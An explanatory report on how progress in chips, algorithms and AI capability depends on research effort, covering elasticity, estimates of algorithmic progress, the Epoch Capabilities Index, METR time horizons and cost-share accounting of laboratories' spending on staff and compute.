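# How progress in computer hardware, software and AI research depends on effort and investment

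## What it means for progress to depend on effort

Computer hardware, computer software and artificial intelligence (AI) have all improved quickly for decades. Chips carry out more calculations each second, programs reach the same result with fewer calculations, and AI systems handle tasks that earlier ones could not. This progress depends on engineers who design the chips, researchers who invent and test the programs, and the costly machines both groups need. Research effort is the combined quantity of these inputs (people, computing power and, lately, the work of AI systems). It is adjusted for price changes, so a pay rise alone does not count as more research.

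If the money going into chip design, algorithms or AI research doubled next year, or stopped growing, how would the rate of progress change? The answer depends on three claims that people often fail to distinguish.

The weakest claim is that progress needs some effort. If every chip designer quit, chips would stop getting better. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it is nearly useless for setting a budget, because a field might need its first hundred researchers and gain nothing from the next hundred.

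A stronger claim is that more effort brings faster progress. A field that improves its product by 10 percent a year with 100 researchers might improve it by 14 percent a year with 200.

The last claim is that steady progress takes ever-growing effort, because each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If the first 10 percent improvement takes 100 researchers one year, and each further 10 percent takes 5 percent more work than the last, the fifteenth improvement takes about 198 researcher-years. A team of 100 would need almost two years for it. To keep making one improvement a year, the team would have to nearly double by then.

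Evidence for one claim does not establish the others. Imagining an empty design office supports only the weakest claim. A chart in which spending and performance rise together fits the last claim well, but it would look much the same if success attracted money rather than resulting from it.

### Levels, growth rates and elasticity

A technology level is how good a technology is on a chosen measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip. Its growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises in a year. The difference matters because effort can raise the level without lastingly changing the growth rate. If a lucky discovery lifts a level from 100 to 150 and growth then returns to its earlier 10 percent a year, the technology stays better than it would have been but improves no faster than before.

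A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially. At 10 percent a year, 100 becomes 110, then 121, then about 133. Doubling time is a convenient way to express the pace. A quantity doubles in a little over seven years at 10 percent annual growth and in two years at 41 percent.

Elasticity measures dependence as the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1 percent change in another, with other inputs held fixed. In the field that went from 10 to 14 percent a year when its staff doubled, the elasticity of the pace of progress with respect to staff is about one half, so 1 percent more researchers would raise the pace by about half a percent, from 10 percent a year to 10.05 percent. An elasticity of zero means that extra researchers add nothing, and an elasticity of one means that doubling their number doubles the pace. The condition that other inputs stay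 fixed matters because twice as many researchers sharing the same machines may find out very little more.

In these terms, the three claims imply different answers to the budget question. Economists treat the claims as cases of a single equation, but readers can see the pattern without it.

| What is true of the field | Effort doubles at once, then grows as before | Effort stops growing |
|---|---|---|
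| It needs some effort, and more adds nothing | No change | No change |
| More effort means faster progress, and improvements do not get harder | Lastingly faster growth | Growth continues at its present rate |
| Improvements get harder, so steady growth needs rising effort | Faster growth for a while, then the old rate again from a higher level | Growth slows year after year |

### Where chips, software and research meet

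An AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A toy model that predicts rent from floor area could have a single weight. With a weight of 20, it predicts a rent of 1,000 for a flat of 50 square metres. If the true rent is 1,100, training raises the weight towards 22. A training run repeats this kind of correction an enormous number of times across the model's weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training a leading model lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

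Training compute is the number of calculations used in a training run. If 10,000 chips each complete 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second for 100 days, the total is about 8.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists a little under a third of that for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Doubling the number of chips, their speed or the length of the run would double the total.

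Hardware covers the chips and the machinery around them. Software covers algorithms and, in AI, the training data as well. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and a better one can greatly reduce the computing needed. A program searching for a name in an alphabetical list of a million may need a million checks if it reads from the top, but only about 20 if it repeatedly checks the middle name and discards the half that can't contain the one it is looking for. In its guide to the subject, Epoch AI defines software progress in AI as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method needs only a third of the compute, a developer can train an equally capable model with less compute, or use the original amount to train a model that would previously have needed three times as much.

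AI research is the work of finding such methods, preparing better data and testing what works in larger models. It uses computing power both for experiments and for running finished models. Its effects are hard to separate from those of spending alone. A company that buys twice as many of last year's chips can train a more capable model without any new discovery, and the gain will appear on a chart of AI progress just as a gain from a new algorithm would. Not all improvement now comes from larger training runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 it has come increasingly from refining models after the first stage of training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer.

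### The AI Impacts agenda of 2015

Understanding how effort affects AI progress requires first knowing how much of the improvement comes from hardware and how much from software. AI Impacts, a group that gathers evidence on when advanced AI might arrive, set out an early agenda for studying this in *Research topic*. The post appears between others dated 11 and 27 February 2015 in the group's monthly archive (AI Impacts, 2015). The group wrote that little seemed to have been done on the subject and that, as far as it knew, the question of whether hardware and software can substitute for each other had received "almost no attention".

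The idea of substitution came from a blog post earlier that month, *How AI timelines are estimated* (Grace, 2015). It observed that about half of the published analyses of when human-level AI would arrive extrapolated from hardware. They estimated how much computation a brain performs, worked out when that much would become cheap, and added a guess for the software. Grace objected that many mixtures of hardware and software can give the same performance. In the board game Go, a strong program called MoGo running 64 simulations played as well as a weak one called FatMan running 1,024, though each of FatMan's simulations probably took less computing. A line through all the mixtures that perform equally well is an indifference curve. The arrival of cheap hardware is a good guide to the arrival of AI if the curve shows that a little extra hardware makes up for a great deal of missing software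 skill, but a poor one if it takes a great deal of hardware to make up for a little missing skill. Grace had seen data on these curves only for parts of chess and Go.

The agenda lists nine projects based on this. AI Impacts roughly estimated how many hours each would take, rated its value out of 10, and warned readers not to take the value ratings very seriously.

| Project | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
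| Compare simple models of how hardware and software combine | 30 | 5 |
| Look for past cases of early software on modern hardware, or the reverse | 80 | 7 |
| Solve a 1980s problem with modern methods on 1980s hardware | 2,000 | 9 |
| Attempt modern problems with 1970s or 1980s methods on modern hardware | 2,000 | 8 |
| Separate hardware's effect from software's in existing performance records | 100 | 8 |
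| Ask AI researchers which of the two drove the progress they saw | 20 | 7 |
| Look for cases where the hardware in use suddenly improved | 80 | 4 |
| Ask researchers whether better hardware changes software research | 20 | 7 |
| Think through models of how hardware and software progress interact | 10 | 5 |

The whole list comes to 4,340 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work, and the two historical re-creations account for 4,000 of those hours. The re-creations hold hardware fixed, so if modern methods beat the old results on the old machines, the difference is due to software. The 100-hour project is a quicker substitute. It measures how much a Go program gains from each doubling of hardware, multiplies that by the number of doublings, and attributes the rest of the improvement to software. AI Impacts itself pointed out that the gain from a small increase in hardware may not hold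 over a large one, and that old software often cannot make use of a much bigger machine.

All nine projects concern what chips and software contribute to AI, and none covers what people and money contribute to chips and software. A companion list, AI Impacts' *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), came closer. It proposed estimating the size of the AI field, the ratio of its spending on hardware to its spending on researchers, and the change in the number of scientists and engineers, for comparison with the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) still included measuring hardware's share of progress in a single area of AI. It also proposed modelling a loop in which research effort produces better AI, which then makes research effort more productive.

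### Why forecasts depend on the answer

Many technology forecasts extend a past trend. If that trend depended on rising budgets, progress will slow when budget growth slows, and forecasters can't predict the slowdown from the trend alone.

By Epoch AI's count, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every six months, and most of the growth came from higher spending. A separate Epoch AI breakdown, covering the largest models since 2018, puts total growth at about 4.2-fold a year. The number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. These three multiply to less than the total because the records have different gaps. If developers froze the number of chips and the length of runs, faster chips alone would increase training compute less than sixfold over five years, compared with about 1,260-fold on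 the old trend. Even that growth would require developers to be able to afford the newer chips, because it is based on speed per chip, not per dollar.

The size of a budget can also directly change when a milestone is reached. Grace noted that forecasters often asked when hardware equal to a brain would cost $1,000, although someone would surely pay $1 million. At the rate computing was getting cheaper, using the lower figure made the forecast date about fifteen years later.

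Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI capability. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while computing power also grew at a steady rate. In their model, more computing power allows both larger training runs and more experiments to improve algorithms, so halving its growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI systems will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in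 the slow period.

The result depends on an explicit assumption that computing power, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up software progress with a fixed stock of chips. Adding human labour to the model changes the result little if hiring slows along with computing, but a good deal if it does not. The evidence for the assumption is thin, and Whitfill and colleagues did not consider it decisive. Within two families of models, each trained with the same methods at several sizes, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar and fairly constant rate, with some levelling off at the top.

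The slowdown has not begun. Compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to an 18 November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The rule could still fail before spending levels off. If the time horizon started to grow much faster while computing power kept growing at its old pace, something besides the amount of computing power would have to be driving the change.

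## How improvement in chips, software and AI capability is measured

Chips, software and AI models can each be measured in several ways, and the choice of measure can affect the estimated rate of improvement more than the data does. Two years of chip design brought a 50 percent improvement on one measure and a threefold improvement on another. Estimates of software progress from a single collection of AI models range from under threefold to 20-fold a year.

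### Chips

The oldest measure is transistor density, the number of electronic switches that fit on a square millimetre of chip. Moore's law is the observation that this number doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. Companies with a fixed budget care more about price-performance, the calculations per second they get for each dollar, while those whose data centres are short of electricity care about calculations per second for each watt.

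Nvidia's specifications for two successive generations of its AI training chips show how far these measures can drift apart.

| Measure | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 66 million | 98 million | 1.5-fold |
| Calculations per second | 312 trillion | 989 trillion | 3.2-fold |
| Calculations per second per watt | 0.78 trillion | 1.41 trillion | 1.8-fold |
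| Calculations per second per dollar, if the H100 costs twice as much | | | 1.6-fold |

The H100 draws 700 watts where the A100 drew 400, so part of its extra speed comes from using more power. The last row uses an assumed price because large buyers negotiate privately. At equal prices, the gain per dollar would be 3.2-fold. The table counts arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, but the H100 can also process less precise 8-bit numbers at twice the speed. A developer whose training run tolerates the lower precision gets more than six times the A100's 16-bit speed.

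In Grace's 2015 example, the price of a brain's worth of computing falls from $1 million to $1,000 in about fifteen years, which requires price-performance to grow about 58 percent a year. That is well above the pace of Moore's law, and using the Moore's law rate instead would delay the $1,000 price by five years.

Recent figures for AI chips combine the effects of better designs and larger orders. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips. Their combined computing power doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The average chip shipped was about a fifth faster than three months earlier because buyers moved to a more powerful model that already existed. Across the industry, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about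 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That figure reflects how much computing the world is buying and is a poor guide to how fast chips improve.

Calculations per second can also understate progress. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly and often waits for them. Faster memory then helps more than faster arithmetic. Bogaart and colleagues note that gains in running finished models can be much larger than gains in calculations per second, and Epoch AI has built a separate index to track them.

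### Software and effective compute

Epoch AI's guide uses a graph to explain software progress, the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows capability. Models of different sizes trained with the same method form a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, and the distance it moves shows the efficiency gain. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the training compute actually used.

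Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ calculations. Two years later, its methods need only a ninth as much compute for the same result, a threefold gain each year. It trains a new model with 16 times as many calculations, or 1.6 × 10²⁵. Matching that model with the old methods would take nine times as many, 1.44 × 10²⁶. Effective compute has therefore grown 144-fold, the product of a 9-fold gain from software and a 16-fold increase in physical computing.

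Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made this calculation for 2014 to 2023. Software improved by a factor of about 22,000 and physical compute grew by a factor of about a million, for a combined factor of about 22 billion. Measured in doublings, physical compute accounted for a little under two thirds of the growth. This is roughly the split between hardware and software that AI Impacts was looking for in 2015, except that "hardware" here includes growth from spending more money on it. The factor of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large, and could hardly have done so, because nobody in 2014 was training language models with enough compute to make the comparison.

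### Two ways to estimate the rate

One method tracks how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. A researcher picks a narrow band of test scores, finds the first model to score within it, then finds later models that did so with less training compute than any before them. A line through these models gives the yearly fall in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried ten bands and found yearly falls from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

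Each band held only 6 to 12 models, so one unusual pair can badly distort a trend line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction in training compute every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median band gave 16-fold progress a year, and an average weighted by Scher's trust in each band gave 60-fold. "Catch-up" progress is the reduction in the training compute needed to match a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can reduce that compute by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, but Epoch AI's guide points out that this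 doesn't help anyone get beyond the strongest model.

The other method fits a single equation to all the models at once. Ho and colleagues started in 2024 from a known regularity in how language models learn to predict text:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants to estimate. Error falls as either N or D grows. To include software progress, the equation multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the model's release date, so better methods have the same effect as a bigger model and more training text. Fitted to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the equation implied that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, usually quoted as 3. The figure is now historical,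 since the data end in 2023, and it covers only the first stage of training.

Ho and colleagues used a simpler equation in 2025:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b represents the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share a training method. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising 0.297 a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(1.77), or about 6, each year.

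Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it cause large errors in the estimated gain. Using the Llama 2 family alone gave k = 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly gain. Using Llama 3.1 gave k = 0.12 and a 20-fold gain, and nobody knows why it differs. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure gave 2.7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on which leading models are included, but this method biases the gain downwards because it attributes some software progress to compute. A least-squares fit on both compute and release date gave 20-fold, but the two rise together, so their effects are hard to separate.

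Whitfill and colleagues estimated software progress from the time horizon. Within model families, 1 percent more training compute was associated with a horizon about 0.45 percent longer. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, which at that elasticity requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute has grown a little over fourfold a year, so software has to account for the remaining factor of about three. Their own calculation, using the models with data on both horizon and training compute, gave a factor of 3.5.

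| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | Fixed capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least squares | Statistical model | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
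| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model using time horizons | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Scher for MIRI, 2025 | Fixed capability, then judgement | 16-fold (median), 20-fold (judgement) | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, February 2026 | Judgement, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Some of the ranges are 95 percent intervals, some show the spread between model families or score bands, and those for the two judgements are 80 percent ranges. The interval in the first row is much wider than the one published in 2024, about 1.8 to 6.3, because it uses updated data. Ho, who led the first two studies, suggested that his own figure of 10 might change from day to day.

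Other estimates are broadly similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several figures, including a guess of about 4-fold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3-fold a year based on the falling price of using openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's guide compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training compute but scored far better on a broad knowledge test. The difference implies progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

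This evidence can't support an estimate much more precise than "several times a year". That range is wide for forecasting, because over five years 3-fold annual progress multiplies effective compute by 243, while 10-fold annual progress multiplies it by 100,000.

### Why the estimates disagree

AI progress is hard to measure in large part because the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute their models used, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the models out. The main 2025 result depends entirely on slopes from three Llama families with four models each.

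Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are also an imperfect measure. A benchmark typically becomes too easy within a year or two, and its scores then no longer separate good models from better ones. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing tests whose results AI companies publish with other tests. Models scored slightly higher on the first group, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but a random split of the tests could easily have produced a gap that size.

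Laboratories use different methods, but the 2024 equation gives every model released on a given day the same software quality. A laboratory with better methods may also have more compute, so the equation can't separate the effects of the two on its model's performance. Parker Whitfill raised this objection. In Epoch AI's guide, Ho calls it potentially "devastating" and accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

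The 2024 study left out post-training, the refinement of a model after the first stage of training. Later studies capture some of the capability that post-training adds, but there is almost no public data on the compute it takes, so their estimates can count extra compute as better software. By one estimate in the guide, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were equivalent to a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. For post-training as a whole, the guide lists only an informal figure of 3-fold a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it.

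Nearly all these studies also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found far smaller savings in small runs than in large ones. None of the studies can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Software progress needs a measure of capability to hold fixed, and forecasters often want to track capability for its own sake. Single benchmarks do this badly over long periods, because a test hard enough for today's models would give every older one a score of zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues set out the original method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers:

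expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's steepness. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a steepness of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above should score 88 percent. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but they can be placed on the same scale because models released between them were tested on benchmarks from both periods. The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

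The scale for C and D has to be chosen, because the data don't determine it. The equation predicts the same scores if every C and D doubles and every α halves, or if 10 is added to every C and D. For the public index, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a version of GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI switched to a new statistical model in November 2026 to get better estimates of uncertainty (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174.

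Since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the highest score has risen about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI. But a single score hides differences between subjects, and which company leads can depend on the subject. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

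Epoch AI calls a value on its ECI index "an abstract number". The essay *General capability* expands on this by comparing the index to IQ. The index can rank models, but the steps from 130 to 140 and from 160 to 170 may differ in size, so a straight line on a chart of ECI over time is weak evidence that AI is improving steadily.

In the original study, Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 units a year on their scale. They also found a formula that converts a model's score into its time horizon fairly well. GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to about 4 minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 to about 3 hours. By this formula, gaining 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so the same progress is linear on one measure and exponential on the other.

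### METR's time horizon

The time horizon measures AI capability in a more familiar unit, the time a task takes skilled people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gave AI models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate drops to 50 percent.

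Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November 2026 that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) explained that it had to build such tasks because the original ones mostly took people eight hours or less. Horizons are now growing nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling on which Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts, while compute spending at the leading companies is rising three- to fourfold a year. These figures cast doubt on their rule that the horizon grows in proportion to computing power, unless the change of tasks explains much of the difference.

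METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. One untested possibility is that METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

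A time horizon in hours depends on which people were timed and on which tasks. Models did worse on the tasks in METR's newer tests that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons at 80 percent reliability, inferred from ECI scores, with what OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from converting ECI scores to horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. But the choice of tasks can change a horizon thirtyfold, so the horizon depends on the tasks as much as on the model.

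The scale is also odd at the top. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original paper, observes that a system able to do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely capable. As a system approached that point, its horizon would have to grow faster and faster, even if its underlying ability improved at a steady pace.

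These choices have led to different estimates of the same speed-up. Epoch AI reports that AI progress sped up in 2024 by 90 percent on the ECI but by 40 percent on METR's measure. The method used to detect a speed-up also affects the result. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no speed-up, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

Software progress partly avoids this problem because it is measured in compute. The compute needed to match GPT-4 is the same whether GPT-4's capability is scored as 1.60, 126 or four minutes. The fixed-capability method therefore gives the same result on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. The statistical method's result can change with the scale, because the method assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a relationship that is linear on one capability scale can be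 curved on another.

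## How research effort is counted in money, people and computing power

Chip specifications and benchmark scores measure the results of research, but estimating how progress depends on effort also requires a measure of effort. Spending is the easiest to find because companies record it in their accounts, but the same sum buys different amounts of research in different years.

### Dividing by the wage

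Economists usually measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. Suppose a company spent $100 million on research in 2010, when a skilled worker cost $100,000 a year, and $300 million in 2025, when one cost $200,000. Spending tripled, but the effective number of researchers rose only from 1,000 to 1,500. Adjusting for consumer prices instead would overstate the growth in effort if wages rose faster than those prices. For example, if consumer prices had risen 40 percent, effort would seem to have more than doubled.

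The method has some advantages over counting researchers. It includes laboratory equipment, converted into the number of people the same money could have hired. It also counts someone who earns twice the usual wage as two researchers, which is sensible if the pay reflects skill, but less so in a bidding war. If one AI company doubles its offers to hire people away from another, the general wage for skilled workers hardly moves, so the effective number of researchers goes up even though the same people are doing the same work.

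AI research has a more serious problem because much of the money goes on computing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how AI might speed up its own development, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that no off-the-shelf price index fits such a budget, because computing gets cheaper quickly and wages do not.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
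| Researchers | 1,000 | 1,100 | +10% |
| Cost of each researcher | $400,000 | $420,000 | +5% |
| Chip-hours for experiments | 300 million | 420 million | +40% |
| Price of a chip-hour | $2.00 | $1.70 | −15% |
| Total spending | $1,000 million | $1,176 million | +17.6% |

Dividing by the wage gives 2,500 effective researchers in the first year and 2,800 in the second, a rise of 12 percent. That is barely more than the 10 percent growth in staff, although the laboratory also ran its chips for 40 percent more hours. The true growth in effort must lie between 10 and 40 percent, and calculating it requires a weight for each input.

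### The cost-share rule

Cunningham and colleagues weight computing and staff by their shares of the laboratory's budget. In the first year, 1 percent more researchers would have cost $4 million and 1 percent more computing $6 million. A laboratory trying to minimize its costs would shift money between the two until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of research. At that point, $6 million of extra computing adds one and a half times as much research as $4 million of extra staff. If 1 percent more of both inputs means 1 percent more research effort, computing must contribute 0.6 percent and staff 0.4 percent. These are the elasticities of research effort with respect to computing and staff, and they equal each input's share of spending.

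In symbols, let R be research effort, Xᵢ the quantity of an input, pᵢ its price and Sᵢ its share of spending. Minimising cost requires

pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

where μ is the same number for every input. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ and dividing by total spending gives

Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ) × (Xᵢ/R)

The right-hand side is the elasticity of effort with respect to that input. The growth rate of effort is then a weighted average:

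growth of R = S_L × growth of L + S_E × growth of E + S_K × growth of K

Here L is the number of human researchers, E is experimental compute (the computing power spent on experiments) and K is inference compute (the computing power used to run AI models as research assistants).

For large changes, the growth rates should be logarithmic. An equivalent method is to raise each input's growth factor to the power of its share and multiply the results. For the invented laboratory, which has no AI assistants, this gives 1.10^0.4 × 1.40^0.6, or 1.27. Research effort therefore grew 27 percent, more than twice the wage method's estimate.

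Starting with spending and removing price changes gives the same answer. Average prices changed by a factor of 1.05^0.4 × 0.85^0.6, or 0.925, and dividing the 1.176-fold growth in spending by 0.925 gives 1.27. A price index for AI research is therefore possible in principle, but building one requires the price of each input and its share of the budget, and companies publish very little of either.

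The assumption that 1 percent more of everything gives 1 percent more effort is only a convention. If researchers in a bigger team duplicate one another's work, that loss is counted in the step from effort to discoveries, so it needn't be counted in effort too. The assumption that laboratories minimise cost matters more. A laboratory that can't get as many chips as it wants would gain more from extra computing than computing's share of its budget implies. Cunningham and colleagues reply that even then the shares show what the laboratory believes each input is worth.

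Computing power has been scarce recently. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's share prospectus, the company blamed a fall in its profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term computing. The price a laboratory pays for computing can therefore rise for a while even as new chips do more work per dollar.

### Staff and research compute

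The number of people at the leading laboratories has grown about two- to threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates in that range, one from Epoch AI for total staff from 2023 to 2025 and one from Whitfill and Wu for Anthropic and OpenAI from 2022 to 2024. Both include all employees, so they track growth in research staff only if researchers stayed a constant share of the workforce. A company that hired mostly salespeople after launching a successful product would seem to have increased its research effort when it had not.

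Comparing companies is harder still. Epoch AI looks for reports of full-time, permanent staff, but it counts the main AI division for Google and the whole company, including support staff, for OpenAI. Companies also differ in what they contract out.

Counting only the compute that went into a company's published models misses most of the research. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents the company had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion and arrived at about $5 billion for research and development together. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

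Only about a tenth of that sum paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments at various scales, generating training data, basic research and models that were never released. Most of the spending on final runs seems to have gone to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The cost would be roughly $390 million in the middle of those ranges, and $130 million or $1.2 billion at the extremes.

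For most other models, researchers know something about the number of calculations but not about the chips, so they estimate the cost with a formula:

cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves in practice. Multiplying the peak speed per second by utilisation and by 3,600 gives the number of calculations a chip performs in an hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ calculations on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second needs 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allowed for utilisation between 15 and 35 percent and prices between $1.50 and $3. Within those ranges, the same run could cost between $12 million and $56 million.

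Denain and Wu applied the formula to two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared each company's research compute over a year with the estimated cost of the models it released about three months later.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
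| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure is uncertain because around 40 percent of its final-run spending is an estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving Hailuo out of the final runs lowers their share of spending to about 12 percent, but that is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo experiments. These figures are also shares of spending, and final runs account for a larger share of the calculations because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

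Anyone who measured research effort by published models would miss between three quarters and nine tenths of the computing, and could get the direction of change wrong. For example, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025.

### How much of the cost is computing

The weights in the cost-share rule depend on how a laboratory divides its budget between people and machines. Epoch AI has collected figures for three companies.

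| Company and period | Research compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,900 million, including other costs | 0.59 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 0.72 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 0.75 |

This suggests a weight of roughly 0.6 to 0.75 for computing. In older work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Cottier and colleagues similarly estimated that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model. The table's staff column includes people who do no research, which makes computing's share too low. But the computing column includes final training runs, which are arguably not research because they apply what a laboratory has already learned. Excluding them lowers the MiniMax and Z.ai shares to about 0.7.

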